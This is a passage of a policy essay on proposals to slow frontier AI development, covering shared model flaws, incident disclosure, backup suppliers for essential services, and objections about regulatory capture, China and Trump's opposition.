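A regulator can also make mistakes. If it approves every company's model with the same inadequate test, all the models may reach the market with the same fault. It could favour companies with friends in government, so Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

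### Preparing for failures that happen together

Slower development leaves more time to find shared flaws but does not remove them. Suppose five companies' models have the same flaw, and each company has a 10% chance per month of an incident that reveals it. If each company repairs the flaw only after its own incident, there will be about 3.6 incidents in a year on average. If the first incident leads all five to repair it by the end of the month, the average falls to about 1.2.

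Companies have reasons to keep quiet about serious incidents, since a report can attract lawsuits and bad publicity, and may teach attackers how to exploit the flaw. Amodei's first principle would require companies to disclose these incidents publicly and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Other developers also need those details quickly, and companies could share them at the meetings the accord calls for. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told *Newsweek* that disclosing errors would influence how companies behave and increase demand for regulation.

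Sharing warnings does not help if one event sets off the same flaw everywhere on the same day. Hospitals and banks then need a substitute without the flaw, or a way to work without AI. Governments could require essential services to keep a second supplier and practise switching to it. They would also have to check that the second supplier's model fails in different cases.

Some of the 2026 measures could make companies more likely to fail in the same way. If all the companies follow the same standards and hire the same evaluators, they may all miss the same danger. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect both. OpenAI has also decided to use three other organisations, which offers some protection.

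### Objections and replies

Critics quickly called the July statement virtue signalling, naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the industry they govern. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds merit in all of these complaints and adds that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. After the September essay, the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

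Anthropic's recent measures partly answer Sacks. They are voluntary, and some have delayed products, but the company adopted a wait of only 14 days. Sacks's test would treat a developer as insincere for not going much further alone, even though a developer that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown could have good reason not to.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when the appeals began, and warnings about the power of AI can be good advertising. But Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, which a company about to sell shares would not want. OpenAI put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic listed in November and announced its training delay 11 days later,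 when the news could no longer reduce what it had raised. Its shares rose after the announcement.

Rules on pace could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If complying costs $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion will hardly notice, but one with revenue of $200 million will spend half of it. If all companies may improve only at the same rate, their ranking will never change. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by applying the rules only to models near the frontier, as Amodei's principles do, which would let smaller companies catch up before the limits affected them. But this would bring more companies close to the lead, which is dangerous according to several of the race models.

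Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while he supports measures to deny it chips. China's government could see this as a plan to preserve America's lead, and a government has little reason to sign an agreement under which it expects to stay behind. Amodei's answer is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but that is unlikely to persuade China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. Huang also has an interest in the outcome, because his company sells the chips.

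President Trump is the most immediate obstacle to a slowdown. He has dismissed calls for new safety rules, promised not to "stifle" AI and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies, including his own, as a complete solution. A slowdown would also have economic costs. Martin cites a projection that AI spending could account for as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. Trump's supporters might be receptive to Leicht's argument that moderate pacing now could prevent a much harsher crackdown after a disaster.

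Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Cohen expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of the votes in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may be willing to work with Democrats on safety.
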